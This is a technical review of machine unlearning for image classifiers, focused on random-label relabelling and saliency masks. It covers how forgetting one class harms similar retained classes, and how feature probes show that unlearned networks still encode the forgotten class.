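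When the forgotten examples are scattered, a larger forget set makes the retrained model worse because it has less data to learn from. Fan and colleagues increased the share of CIFAR-10 to be forgotten from 10% to 50%. Test accuracy with random labels fell from 92.83% to 91.31%, while the retrained model's fell further, from 94.26% to 91.72%, so the gap shrank from 1.4 points to 0.4. On CIFAR-100, the gap widened from 4.1 points to 10.5 as accuracy with random labels fell from 70.03% to 56.75%. The retain term also has less weight as the forget set grows. If the owner mixes all the pictures, the ratio of retained to forgotten ones falls from 9:1 to 1:1.

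### The claim of "virtually no impact"

Graves and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their two methods, relabelling and subtracting recorded updates, have "virtually no impact" on performance on unrelated data. They tested relabelling with the retain set, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-100.

Under those conditions, later results mostly support the claim if it is read as being about average accuracy. Fine-tuning on random labels with a retain term left retained-class accuracy above the retrained model's in all three CIFAR comparisons, and probably within about a point of the original model's on CIFAR-100. The claim doesn't extend to training on the forget set alone, which lowered retained-class accuracy by 2 to 13 points, and the ImageNet result makes it doubtful for larger datasets. The claim also covers only "unrelated" classes, so a class that resembles the forgotten one could lose a lot of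 accuracy without contradicting it.

### How an average hides the loss of one class

When CIFAR-100 loses one class, 99 remain, each with 100 test pictures. If d_k is the change in accuracy for class k, then

change in the average = (d₁ + … + d₉₉) / 99

When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues removed willow trees, accuracy on maple trees fell by 26 points. If nothing else had changed, the average would have fallen by 26/99, or 0.26 points. That is less than the standard deviation of 0.35 points that *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* reports between runs of random labelling on CIFAR-100, so the loss would look like noise. If each of the other 98 classes had gained 0.3 points, the average would even have risen slightly:

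(98 × 0.3 − 26) / 99 ≈ +0.03

A large loss in one class changes the average less when more classes are retained. The same 26-point loss would lower the average by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10, where nine classes remain, but by only 0.03 points on ImageNet, where 999 remain.

A large average loss is just as ambiguous. Fine-tuning on random labels lowered average accuracy on the 199 retained classes of Tiny ImageNet by 5.31 points. This could mean that each class lost about five points, or that the network stopped recognising 16 classes altogether and the rest barely changed. To tell these cases apart, the owner needs the accuracy of each class before and after unlearning, and in the retrained model if there is one.

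## Which retained examples are harmed, and why

An owner who checks accuracy class by class will find that some classes lose much more than others, but unlearning is not to blame for every loss. A network retrained without half of the couch pictures in CIFAR-100 will usually recognise fewer new couches than the original, because it had fewer to learn from. An unlearned network that loses the same amount has done what retraining would do. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, therefore speak of collateral forgetting only when the unlearned network does worse than the retrained one on an example outside the forget set. For a picture x with true label y, one measure of the harm is

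harm(x) = p_y(x) in the retrained model − p_y(x) in the unlearned model

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny reported a 26-point drop in accuracy on maple trees. This is probably collateral forgetting, since a network retrained without willows has one fewer class to confuse with maples. Confirming this would require knowing the retrained network's accuracy on maples.

Dolgova and Stich argue that the harm is concentrated in retained examples whose internal features resemble those of the forgotten ones. They derive this for simple linear models and test it on neural networks.

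### Why similar examples move together

The last layer of a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract from the picture. Logistic regression is such a layer on its own, with two labels and a single logit z = θ · x, where x is now the list of features. The probability of the first label is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Suppose the owner wants to forget one example, x_f, and trains on it with a label ỹ that is 0 or 1 at even odds and redrawn at every step. With learning rate η, each step changes the weights as follows:

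θ ← θ − η (p − ỹ) · x_f

The label affects only the size and sign of the step, which is always a multiple of x_f. After any number of steps, the weights have therefore moved by c · x_f for some number c. This changes the forgotten example's logit by c (x_f · x_f) and the logit of a retained example x_q by c (x_q · x_f). If both feature lists have length 1, then x_f · x_f is 1 and x_q · x_f is their cosine similarity s, so

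change in the retained logit = s × change in the forgotten logit

If the forgotten example's logit falls from 4 to 0, the logits of retained examples fall in proportion to their similarity to it, by 3.2 for a similarity of 0.8 and by 0.4 for a similarity of 0.1. Suppose both retained examples carry the first label and also started at 4. The probability of the correct label falls from 98% to 69% for the more similar example, but only to 97% for the other. An example with a similarity of 0.8 that started at 2 would end at −1.2 and be misclassified. Examples with the second label have negative logits, so the same shift makes the model more confident in their correct label.

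With several forgotten examples, the single similarity becomes a set of coefficients:

change in the retained logit = α₁Δ₁ + … + α_mΔ_m

Δ_i is the change in the logit of forgotten example i. The coefficients α_i give the projection of x_q onto the forgotten examples, which is the weighted sum of them closest to x_q. The effects of moderately similar examples can add up. If two forgotten examples have zero similarity to each other but each has a similarity of 0.6 to the retained one, and both their logits fall from 4 to 0, the retained logit falls by 4.8. If one of their logits rises from −4 to 0 instead, the two effects cancel.

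The random draws also make the outcome vary from run to run. This variation passes through the same coefficients, so it is largest for examples similar to the forget set. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, harms retained examples more generally. If the owner trained on random labels alone with weight decay until the weights stopped changing, every logit would end at zero, even for examples unrelated to the forget set, though in practice owners stop long before that.

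Gradient ascent also harms retained examples that are similar to the removed data. Dolgova and Stich analysed it for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a label. A retained example's squared error exceeds the retrained model's by an amount proportional to the square of its similarity to the removed data, so an example with a similarity of 0.8 is harmed 64 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.1. The excess also grows exponentially with the number of steps. At a learning rate of 0.05, twenty steps do about 13 times as much harm as ten.

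### What training on the retain set repairs

Training on the retain set pulls the shifted logits back. Dolgova and Stich show that, in the linear model, the average logit of every retained training example returns to its value in the retrained model if the owner trains on the whole retain set along with the random labels, for long enough and with weight decay close to zero. Even then, the model can still be wrong on new examples.

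A case with one retained and one forgotten example shows why. Let their similarity again be 0.8, and let the retained example have a logit of 4. Retraining on it alone gives the forgotten example a logit of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, because the two share most of their features. Random labels instead pull the forgotten logit to 0, the value at which both labels are equally likely. The model can satisfy both demands, 4 on the retained example and 0 on the forgotten one. But consider new examples whose features lie between the two:

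| Position of the new example | Retrained model | Random labels with retain set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the retained example | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Halfway | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Three quarters of the way to the forgotten one | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

In general, the difference is the logit that the retrained model would give to the part of the new example that comes from the forgotten ones. Further training on the retain set does not remove this difference, because the model already fits that set perfectly. The difference arises because the owner trained the forgotten example towards 0. If the target had been 3.2, the two models would agree everywhere between the two examples. Dolgova and Stich call this problem target mismatch.

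These results depend on strong assumptions. The features must stay fixed, whereas fine-tuning a network changes them. No training example's features may be a weighted sum of the others', which requires at least as many features as training examples. The original and retrained models must also fit exactly the same logits on the retain set. The result for new examples further requires that the retrained model have the smallest weights that fit the retain set, and that the new example be a weighted sum of training examples.

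The last layer of a ResNet-18 receives 512 features, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so the second assumption fails by a wide margin. With 5,000 forgotten automobiles, weighted sums of their features could probably reproduce any list of 512 features. Projecting a retained picture's features would then leave them unchanged, and the projection would no longer separate trucks from frogs. The theory explains how harm can spread, but it can't predict how much accuracy a particular class will lose.

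### Digits and couches

In the first experiment, Dolgova and Stich removed a whole class, the nines, from a network trained on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They trained the network on the nines with random labels for 300 steps, without the retain set, and compared its accuracy on each other digit with a retrained network's. Over ten repetitions, the digits whose features were closest to those of the nines lost the most accuracy. Gradient ascent gave the same trend. They show the trend only as a line fitted to nine points, which is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

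In the second experiment, Dolgova and Stich removed only half of the 500 training pictures of couches in CIFAR-100 from a ResNet-56, which is deeper and narrower than ResNet-18. As with any partial removal, forget accuracy should not be zero. Random labelling took about as long as fine-tuning on the retain set, so its training evidently included that set. The figures are averages over five runs.

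| | Retrained | Random labels | Fine-tuned on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted couches (forget accuracy) | 47.4% | 73.2% | 79.0% |
| Remaining training couches | 99.7% | 88.2% | 95.2% |
| New couches | 49.6% | 50.2% | 58.6% |
| Whole retain set | 99.9% | 94.6% | 94.1% |

Random labelling made the network miss about 30 of the 250 couches it was supposed to keep, while the retrained network missed about one. The network trained on random labels also forgot too little, since it still recognised 73.2% of the deleted couches. Stronger training on those labels would bring forget accuracy closer to the target, but would probably make the network miss more of the remaining couches.

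Fine-tuning without random labels lowered accuracy on the whole retain set slightly more than fine-tuning with them did, but accuracy on couches fell no more than on other classes. With random labels, accuracy on couches fell about twice as much as on the average class. The random labels therefore probably caused the extra drop on couches, and further training probably caused the general drop. The extra drop barely changes average accuracy on the retain set, because the remaining couches make up only 0.5% of it.

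The comparison with fine-tuning suggests that random labels harmed accuracy on new couches, even though it happened to end up close to the retrained model's. The network had trained on all 500 couches and still recognized couches better than the retrained model, and random labels removed about eight points of that advantage. This also makes the experiment a poor test of the prediction that retained training examples recover and new ones don't. After 20 epochs, the remaining training couches had not recovered, so the network was still far from the limit that the theory describes.

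Dolgova and Stich repeated the experiment with five other classes, again deleting half of each. The last column is for their own method, which replaces the random labels.

| Class | Forget accuracy: retrained | Forget accuracy: random labels | Remaining training pictures: retrained | Remaining training pictures: random labels | Remaining training pictures: small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
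| Road | 86.1% | 91.4% | 100.0% | 94.5% | 99.1% |
| Apple | 79.3% | 88.4% | 99.7% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Hamster | 72.7% | 81.3% | 100.0% | 89.0% | 97.8% |
| Couch | 47.4% | 73.2% | 99.7% | 88.2% | 97.4% |
| Oak tree | 61.1% | 71.5% | 98.9% | 70.7% | 95.0% |
| Shark | 54.9% | 70.7% | 99.7% | 85.0% | 97.2% |

The more the network forgot the deleted pictures, the worse it generally did on the remaining ones. This agrees with the linear model, in which the retained logits move in proportion to the forgotten ones. Accuracy on oak trees had a standard deviation of 27 points between runs, while accuracy on the whole retain set varied by less than one point. The theory also predicts this contrast, although a few failed runs could produce it too.

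The harm was greatest when few pictures of the class remained. Dolgova and Stich used random labelling to make a small transformer unlearn 90% of the nines in SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The network then classified 99.6% of the retain set correctly but only 36.3% of the remaining nines, compared with 100% of those nines after retraining.

Random labels work worst when only part of a class is deleted, because nearly identical pictures with the same true label stay in the retain set. When a whole class is deleted, the nearest retained pictures belong to other classes and are usually less similar. The 88.2% for couches is therefore a poor guide to how many trucks a network would misclassify after forgetting automobiles. The digit results are closer to whole-class deletion, but they come from training without a retain term.

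### Whether overlap causes the damage

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues had suspected such an effect earlier. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), they suggested that forcing the network to give a confident wrong label to a picture it should forget makes it give the same wrong label to a neighbouring picture in feature space that it should keep. They measured how much the forget and retain sets overlap, or are entangled, with a score that divides the spread of features within each set by the distance between the sets' averages. They then chose forget sets of 3,000 scattered CIFAR-10 pictures with low, medium and high entanglement.

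Their measure of success multiplies three terms, one each for forget, retain and test accuracy. Each term is 1 minus the gap between the unlearned model's accuracy and the retrained model's, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Method | Low entanglement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning at all | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
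| Random labels | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

Random labelling's score fell the furthest, and at every level it was worse than the score for leaving the network unchanged. The score also drops when forget accuracy falls below the retrained model's, as it does with random labels, so we can't tell from it how much of the poor result was harm to retained pictures. The highly entangled sets also contained more pictures that a network gets right only if it has trained on them, which affects the score too.

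Changing the forget set changes many things at once. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and changed the model instead. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia and, for anywhere from none to all of the training, let biology articles update only a small, reserved group of weights. The longer this restriction lasted, the more the features of biology articles separated from those of other articles.

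Wybitul and colleagues then made each model forget biology and compared the damage elsewhere at the same level of forgetting. With two methods, the damage was about a quarter as large in the most separated models as in the most entangled one. With a third, it was 1.3 times smaller, a difference within the margin of error. None of the three methods involved training on changed labels, and the special training may have altered the models in other ways. Still, this is the best evidence so far that overlap in the features causes collateral damage rather than merely accompanying it.

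Similarity between classes only partly explains which retained examples are harmed. In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026) removed sketches of tigers, and accuracy on lions fell by 75%. Removing lions lowered accuracy on tigers by only 9%, although the measured similarity was nearly the same in both directions. Their method deliberately spreads forgetting to similar pictures, so the size of these losses doesn't carry over to random labelling. With the spreading term switched off, similar classes still tended to lose more accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues also note that a model's owner may want some spread, because in a face-recognition system, for example, features of very similar faces could help to reconstruct a deleted one.

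### Labels from a small teacher

If the wrong target causes the harm, the retrained model's own predictions would be the ideal replacement labels. The owner doesn't have them, so Dolgova and Stich approximate them with a small network trained only on retained pictures that resemble the forgotten ones. They call the method local teacher distillation:

1. Run all training pictures through the original network and average the features of the forget set.
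2. Select the retained pictures whose features have the highest cosine similarity to this average. For couches, they used 1,000.
3. Train a small network, the teacher, from scratch on these pictures with their true labels.
4. Let the teacher classify each forgotten picture. Keep its three highest probabilities, rescale them to add up to 1, and use them as a soft replacement label.
5. Fine-tune the original network on the retain set with true labels and on the forget set with the soft labels.

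The linear model gives a reason to choose retained pictures similar to the forgotten one. If the teacher learns from a single retained picture with similarity s to the forgotten one, the remaining error is at most proportional to √(1 − s²). This factor is 0.44 when s is 0.9 and 0.87 when s is 0.5.

Selecting too few pictures can also be a problem, because if they are all couches, the teacher learns to answer "couch" every time. To choose the number without a retrained model, Dolgova and Stich took one step of gradient ascent on a copy of the network and checked which retained pictures were harmed. The harm was concentrated among the most similar pictures, which they used to train the teacher.

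For couches, the method reduced the average gap to the retrained model from 12.2 points with random labels to 2.4. Forget accuracy was 53.4%, six points above the retrained model's, and accuracy on the remaining training couches rose from 88.2% to 97.4%. On SVHN with 90% of the nines deleted, the network correctly classified 93.0% of the remaining nines instead of 36.3%.

The small teacher did not help new pictures of the affected class in the same way. Accuracy on new couches was 43.0%, compared with 49.6% after retraining and 50.2% with random labels. In four of the six CIFAR-100 classes, this accuracy was further from the retrained model's with the small teacher than with random labels, and in a fifth class the two were equal. For sharks, it was 30.8% with the small teacher, compared with 43.3% after retraining. The method mostly protects pictures that the network continues to train on.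 The average gap does not show this because its test accuracy covers all 100 classes.

To find out whether the teacher needs similar pictures, Dolgova and Stich also trained it on randomly chosen and on the least similar ones:

| Teacher's training pictures | Teacher on deleted couches | Final model on deleted couches | Final model on remaining training couches | Final model on new couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
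| Most similar | 47.9% | 53.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% |
| Random | 0.3% | 20.0% | 97.6% | 37.6% |
| Least similar | 0.0% | 15.9% | 96.2% | 37.8% |
| Retrained model, for comparison | 47.4% | 47.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% |

A random sample of 1,000 retained pictures contains only about five couches, so the teacher almost never predicts "couch". Its labels made the network forget far too much, and new couch pictures were harmed more. Similar pictures clearly matter for both results.

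Accuracy on the remaining training couches, by contrast, was at least 96% with every teacher, including one that never recognised a deleted couch. Target mismatch therefore can't be the main reason why random labels left this accuracy at 88.2%. The difference may come from the training itself, since Dolgova and Stich used another optimiser and smaller learning rates for their own method, although they tried the same optimiser for most of the other methods and found no improvement. Labels that stay the same from one epoch to the next may also help. The pattern in the table fits the linear theory well, because accuracy on retained training pictures recovers whatever the labels, while accuracy on new pictures depends on how good the labels are.

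The teacher's size hardly mattered, but it had to be trained directly on the pictures. When it used the original network's features as input, it recognised 98.5% of the deleted couches, because those features already reflected training on them. Replacing the teacher with the average labels of similar retained pictures was faster but left an average gap of at least 12.4 points.

The whole procedure took 227 seconds for couches, compared with 154 for random labelling and 1,559 for retraining. Dolgova and Stich did not report a test on a whole class. If a whole class were removed, the selected pictures would all come from other classes, so a teacher for automobiles would probably predict "truck" most of the time, much as a retrained model does. A forget set with several unrelated kinds of pictures would need a separate selection for each kind, and perhaps several teachers.

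### Protecting the neighbours separately

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* starts from the same problem but protects the similar pictures directly. It divides the retain set into an adjacent part, which resembles the forget set, and a remote part. In its main experiment, a ResNet-18 sorts CIFAR-100 pictures into 20 broad groups, and the forget set is the aquarium fish class from the "fish" group. The other four classes in that group are adjacent, and the remaining 95 classes are remote. The table shows accuracy on the training pictures.

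| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Remote classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 38.4% | 99.98% | not shown here |
| SalUn | 3.2% | 52.3% | 86.4% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 3.6% | 98.4% |
| Two-stage method | 0.0% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

After SalUn, the model no longer recognized almost half of the other fish. After DELETE, it no longer recognized nearly all of them, though its average accuracy over the 99 retained classes was still 94.5%. DELETE removes the whole label, which suits forgetting a whole class but not forgetting one of five kinds of fish that share a label.

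The two-stage method first raises the loss on aquarium fish while holding the loss on the remote classes constant. This first stage leaves out the other fish, and the network stops recognising almost all of them. The second stage retrains the network on them. Before each step, it removes any part of the gradient that would change the loss on aquarium fish or the remote classes.

Keeping the average forget loss constant proved insufficient. Suppose two forgotten pictures each have a loss of 5. If one falls to 0.1 and the other rises to 9.9, the average is unchanged, but the network recognises the first picture again. The second stage therefore also compares the whole list of losses, sorted by size, with the list from the end of the first stage:

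W₂ = √(mean of (a_i − b_i)²)

Here a_i and b_i are the i-th smallest losses in the two lists. In the example, W₂ is 4.9, so the change is now visible. Without this term, the network recognised 18.9% of the aquarium fish again.

The method is designed to reduce forget accuracy to zero, but a retrained model still assigns 38.4% of aquarium fish to the right group. By the standard of retraining, the method therefore forgets too much. It also still does some harm to the other fish, since accuracy on new pictures of them was 78.2%, compared with 83.9% after retraining and only 34.9% with SalUn. The method took 14 minutes, compared with 6 for SalUn and 70 for retraining.

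An owner also has to decide which retained pictures count as adjacent. Broad groups such as "fish" make this easy, but most datasets have none. In a further test, the adjacent set was the 10% of retained pictures that appeared most often among the 20 nearest neighbours of the forgotten ones. The results were similar.

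## What the network still encodes after it stops naming the class

A forget accuracy of zero shows that the network no longer returns the label "automobile". Whether the network can still distinguish automobiles from other pictures depends on the features that its last layer receives, which forget accuracy doesn't measure.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the last layer turns 512 features into ten logits. If h stands for a picture's features and W for the last layer's weights, the logits are Wh, apart from a constant for each class. Adding a vector v to the features leaves the logits unchanged if Wv = 0, because

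W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

A shift in the network's 512 features leaves its ten outputs unchanged if it satisfies ten linear equations, and at least 502 independent directions do. A network could shift all automobiles along one of these directions, far from every other class, and its outputs could still exactly match a retrained model's. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) uses this construction to prove that matching outputs do not guarantee matching features.

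A network can stop naming a class without any change to its features. In an experiment reported in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, only the last layer was fine-tuned on random labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the removed class fell to zero, and accuracy on the retained classes was 93.39%, slightly higher than the 92.93% after training all layers.

In the last layer of a well-trained classifier, each class's weight vector points in nearly the same direction as the average features of that class, μ. The same paper reports that after unlearning, this remains true for the retained classes, but the forgotten class's vector has turned away. For gradient ascent with fixed features and some idealised assumptions, the paper proves that this vector ends up at −(1 − γ)μ, with γ between 0 and 1, pointing opposite to μ. It adds that a similar argument holds for random labels.

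### Three tests of the features

In a linear probe, the evaluator replaces the network's last layer and freezes the rest, trains the new layer on labelled pictures of all classes, including automobiles, and counts how many automobiles the network then recognises.

Prototype recovery needs only a few labelled pictures. Habbati and colleagues averaged the features of five automobile pictures and counted how many other automobile pictures were closer to this average than to the averages of the other classes.

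Cluster coherence measures how tightly the automobiles group together, without any classifier. A common measure is the silhouette:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a picture's average distance to the other automobiles, and b is its average distance to the nearest other class. The score approaches 1 for a compact, isolated class and is negative when pictures lie closer to another class than to their own. *DECAF* (2026) also looks for tight clusters, because a probe needs labels and extra training. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tests whether someone with only the released model and synthetic inputs can recover the class.

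All of these tests need a retrained model as a baseline, because a network can separate a class it was never trained on. Features for wheels and windows, learned from trucks, also help to pick out automobiles. Even an untrained network scores 25.5% on prototype recovery for CIFAR-10, probably because classes differ in colour and texture.

The baseline also depends on how the evaluator trains the probe. Three papers removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 and measured how often a probe recognised it:

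| Source | Original | Random labels | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habbati and colleagues | not given | 97.9% | 91.8% |
| *An Illusion of Unlearning?* | 94.02% | 92.49% | 77.35% |
| Yong and colleagues | 98.20% | 74.68% | 45.14% |

The figure of 74.68% is well above the retrained model's 45.14%, so it looks like partial success only in isolation. Yong and colleagues trained their probe for only ten epochs at a low learning rate, which may explain their low baseline. Their random-label method is called "Amnesiac", but its settings indicate relabelling.

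### The saliency mask and the claim made for it

SalUn was meant to improve random labelling by choosing which weights to change. Fan and colleagues compute the gradient of the forget-set loss L_f, with the true labels, at the original weights. They then build a mask with one entry per weight:

m_i = 1 if |∂L_f/∂θ_i| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

With γ set to the median, training changes only the half of the weights with the largest gradients. These weights presumably matter most to the forgotten pictures, so changing only them should remove the class and do less harm elsewhere. In 2023, Fan and colleagues wrote that weight saliency is "possibly all you need" for unlearning.

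Fan and colleagues' evidence for the mask was the average gap to the retrained model. When they removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the mask reduced the gap from 7.15 points to 1.15, and almost all of that improvement came from the membership inference score. When they removed a whole class, the gap fell from 3.20 to 0.56, entirely because forget accuracy dropped from 10.67% to 0.09%. But the 10.67% may only reflect that the random labels sometimes included the true one. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and they made their comparison with a random mask on image generators.

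### The same result with any mask

In the comparison of masks by Habbati and colleagues, all runs for a class started from the same original network and differed only in which weights could change. Ten classes and three random seeds gave 30 runs per condition on each dataset. These are the averages for CIFAR-10, with silhouettes from one seed:

| | Forget accuracy | Linear-probe recall | Prototype recovery | Silhouette |
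|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 95% | not given | 94.3% | 0.66 |
| Saliency mask | 0% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 0.62 |
| Random mask | 0% | 98.0% | 93.9% | 0.67 |
| No mask | 0% | 97.9% | 93.6% | 0.68 |
| Retrained | 0% | 91.8% | 41.5% | −0.09 |

A test may find no significant difference only because there was too little data. Habbati and colleagues therefore tested whether the conditions differed by less than five percentage points, a margin they fixed in advance. On CIFAR-10, the difference was within that margin for both the probe and prototype recovery. A mask based on squared gradients gave almost the same prototype recovery, 93.4%.

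*An Illusion of Unlearning?* supports the same conclusion. After one CIFAR-10 class was removed, a probe recognised 92.57% of its pictures with SalUn and 92.49% with random labels alone. Assigning each picture to the nearest class average recovered 93.70% with SalUn and 80.25% with random labels alone. When three classes were removed, SalUn's figure was lower, at 68.45% against 73.22%, so its mask had no consistent advantage.

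How much of the class survives depends on the test. Unlearned networks exceed the retrained one by about six points on the probe, but by about 52 on prototype recovery. The probe uses thousands of labelled automobile images, which are enough to find a boundary around the class even in a network that never trained on it. Prototype recovery uses only five, and in such a network automobiles don't form a group compact enough to locate from so few examples.

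### Where the gradient falls

Habbati and colleagues attribute the equal results to where the gradient is concentrated. A ResNet-18 has an initial layer, four blocks of layers and a last layer. Before any mask was applied, the third and fourth blocks and the last layer together received about 92% of the squared gradient of the forget loss on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100. For the random-label loss used in training, the shares were about 99% and 89%. Training therefore mostly changes the same late part of the network, whichever half of the weights a mask selects.

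The features changed in the same place. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two networks arrange the same pictures in feature space, and equals 1 when the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and scale. CKA between the original and unlearned networks stayed at about 0.9 or higher through the third block and fell sharply in the fourth.

A gradient spread evenly over all weights would also have given a figure close to 92%, because those late parts contain about 94% of the network's weights. On CIFAR-100, the early layers received more of the gradient than an even spread would have given them. The fourth block alone has three quarters of the weights, so any large mask will usually leave most of the trainable weights there. This may be enough to explain why the choice of mask mattered so little.

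The saliency mask also depends only weakly on the class. The masks of two different CIFAR-10 classes shared 39.7% of their combined weights, and a class's mask shared 39.5% with one computed from retained pictures. Two random halves of the weights would share one third on average. The mask seems mainly to select weights with large gradients for any picture.

### Forgetting with the late layers frozen

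To test their explanation, Habbati and colleagues froze the fourth block and the last layer and trained only the earlier layers, which contain 24.8% of the weights. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs on the two datasets. The network can therefore stop naming a class even when the weights in its fourth block and last layer don't change.

| | CIFAR-10: probe | CIFAR-10: prototype | CIFAR-100: probe | CIFAR-100: prototype |
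|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | not given | 94.3% | not given | 67.9% |
| Late layers frozen | 96.8% | 92.1% | 92.2% | 59.0% |
| SalUn | 98.0% | 93.2% | 92.5% | 25.5% |
| Retrained | 91.8% | 41.5% | 87.4% | 25.5% |

The early layers can change the input to the frozen layers so that automobiles reach the last layer with features that produce another label. The forget loss is then low, whether or not the automobiles still form a separate group. Changing which layers are updated doesn't alter this, because the loss depends only on the outputs. Habbati and colleagues conclude that erasing the class would require a loss that acts on the features.

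### Why prototype recovery misleads on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, matching the retrained network's prototype recovery is weak evidence that unlearning worked. Recovery was 25.5% with the saliency mask, 26.7% with the random mask and 27.4% with no mask, compared with 25.5% after retraining. An untrained network reached 22.4%, so the retrained score is only slightly above what simple colours and textures can provide. With so many similar classes, the average of five pictures no longer locates the forgotten class reliably, even though a probe still recognises 92.5% of its pictures.

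The frozen-layer runs scored 59.0% on prototype recovery, more than twice SalUn's score, although the probe separated the class equally well in both. Training the late layers moved the prototype score to the level of a retrained network without erasing the class, so an auditor who used only prototype recovery would have approved those networks.

The scores also vary widely between runs. Without a mask, prototype recovery for maple trees was 12.8% with one seed and 56.8% with another. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes to show with this test that the masks are equivalent.

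### How far the matched test reaches

The experiment covers one architecture and 32-by-32-pixel images. Habbati and colleagues trained each original network for 182 epochs, but they retrained only one network per class, for only 40 epochs. Some of the difference from retraining may therefore come from shorter training or from chance, though the comparison between masks doesn't have this problem.

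The probe's recall also seems high, since it exceeds the original network's accuracy on new pictures of the same classes, which was about 95% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. The probe's task may have been easier, or its test may have included training pictures, so its scores are best used for comparisons within this study.

The replacement labels may matter more, since the code probably gave every forgotten picture the next class's label. A single wrong label lets the whole class move together. Giving different automobiles different labels could break up the group if the network learned to tell them apart. The high probe accuracy for random labels in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* suggests that the class usually still stays separable, but the effects may differ in size.

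### Distance from retraining and ease of relearning

Retrained networks differ from one another, so a single one is a narrow standard for comparison. Yong and colleagues trained ten to measure this variation. On pictures of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, the CKA similarity between retrained networks was usually between 0.78 and 0.84. The relabelled network's similarity to the retrained networks was only 0.087, compared with 0.580 for the original network. Relabelling had changed the features a great deal, but had made them less like a retrained network's.

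They also measured how quickly a network relearns the class when fine-tuned on five of the forgotten pictures. Seven of the ten retrained networks took 44 to 48 epochs to recognise 90% of new pictures of the class. Networks treated with selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights most important to the forget set, took only 25 to 35. None of the three relabelled networks reached 90% within the time allowed, even though a probe recognised far more of the class in them than in a retrained network.

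Larger experiments show another way to lose the class structure. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* removed 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a ResNet-50. Most methods left features closer to the original network's than to a retrained one's. Random labelling and SalUn, both run without the retain set, left features that resembled neither network's, and plots showed the forgotten classes scattered across all the others. A low score for the forgotten class is therefore a good result only if the features still work for other tasks. To check this, the paper classifies pictures from other datasets by their nearest neighbours in feature space.

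### Methods that act on the features

Some methods try to remove the class from the features themselves. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* proposes class-mean features (CMF), which sets each class's last-layer weights to the average features of that class. Training can then no longer suppress a label just by turning its weight vector away. The paper combines CMF with existing methods, including UNSIR, which uses noise to damage what the network knows about the class and then repairs the rest with the retain set. These are the results for one CIFAR-10 class:

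| Method | Forget accuracy | Probe on forgotten class | Accuracy on retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.00% | 92.49% | 92.93% |
| Random labels with CMF | 80.70% | 85.71% | 94.27% |
| UNSIR | 0.48% | 85.29% | 91.84% |
| UNSIR with CMF | 12.91% | 31.16% | 91.79% |
| Retrained | 0.00% | 77.35% | 94.74% |

With random labels, CMF mostly prevented the forgetting, since the network still correctly classified four in five of the pictures. The paper states that CMF consistently brings probe accuracy well below the retrained model's, but it did not with random labels on CIFAR-10. UNSIR with CMF did bring probe accuracy far below the retrained model's, and its accuracy on the retained classes was about three points lower than with retraining.

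Feature-based methods can also do well on one test and badly on another. Yong and colleagues compared seven methods, including POUR-P, which projects the features just before the last layer. POUR-P had the second-highest CKA with retrained networks, at 0.627. But a probe recognised 83.38% of the forgotten class from its features, the highest of the seven. *DECAF* proposes breaking up the forgotten class's clusters, which addresses coherence more directly.

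### Which aims need more than a changed output

If a model retrained without the forgotten class still separates it from the other classes, separable features don't prove that training on that class left a trace. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* attributes this separability to transfer, meaning that features learned for some classes can also work for others. How much the separability matters depends on why the owner wants to remove the class.

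A shop that stops selling a product may only want its classifier to stop returning that label. In that case, changing the output is enough, and blocking that label's logit would take less compute than unlearning.

Assessing the privacy risk requires comparing the unlearned network with one retrained without the deleted class. In a face-recognition system, someone with the weights and five photographs of a deleted person could try prototype recovery. On CIFAR-10, this recovered about 93% of the forgotten pictures after unlearning and 41.5% after retraining, and the difference comes at least partly from the deleted data. The figures could differ for faces, because a good face network also separates people who weren't in its training data. The risk is smaller if the company keeps the weights private and returns only labels, since an outsider then can't measure the features directly.

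Habbati and colleagues recommend that a company that has to document a deletion test the features as well as the outputs, and they warn against assuming that a saliency mask provides any privacy guarantee. These experiments don't establish what a regulator would accept as erasure. If the standard is that the data no longer influences the model, a forget accuracy of zero is weak evidence that the model meets it.

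Retraining may not be enough to stop people from using a released network to recognise a class. In Habbati and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, a retrained model with a new last layer trained on labelled pictures recognised 91.8% of the class. The owner would have to make the class less separable than retraining does, as UNSIR with CMF did, and then measure how much data and training it takes to recover the class.

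## When the class label and the concept differ

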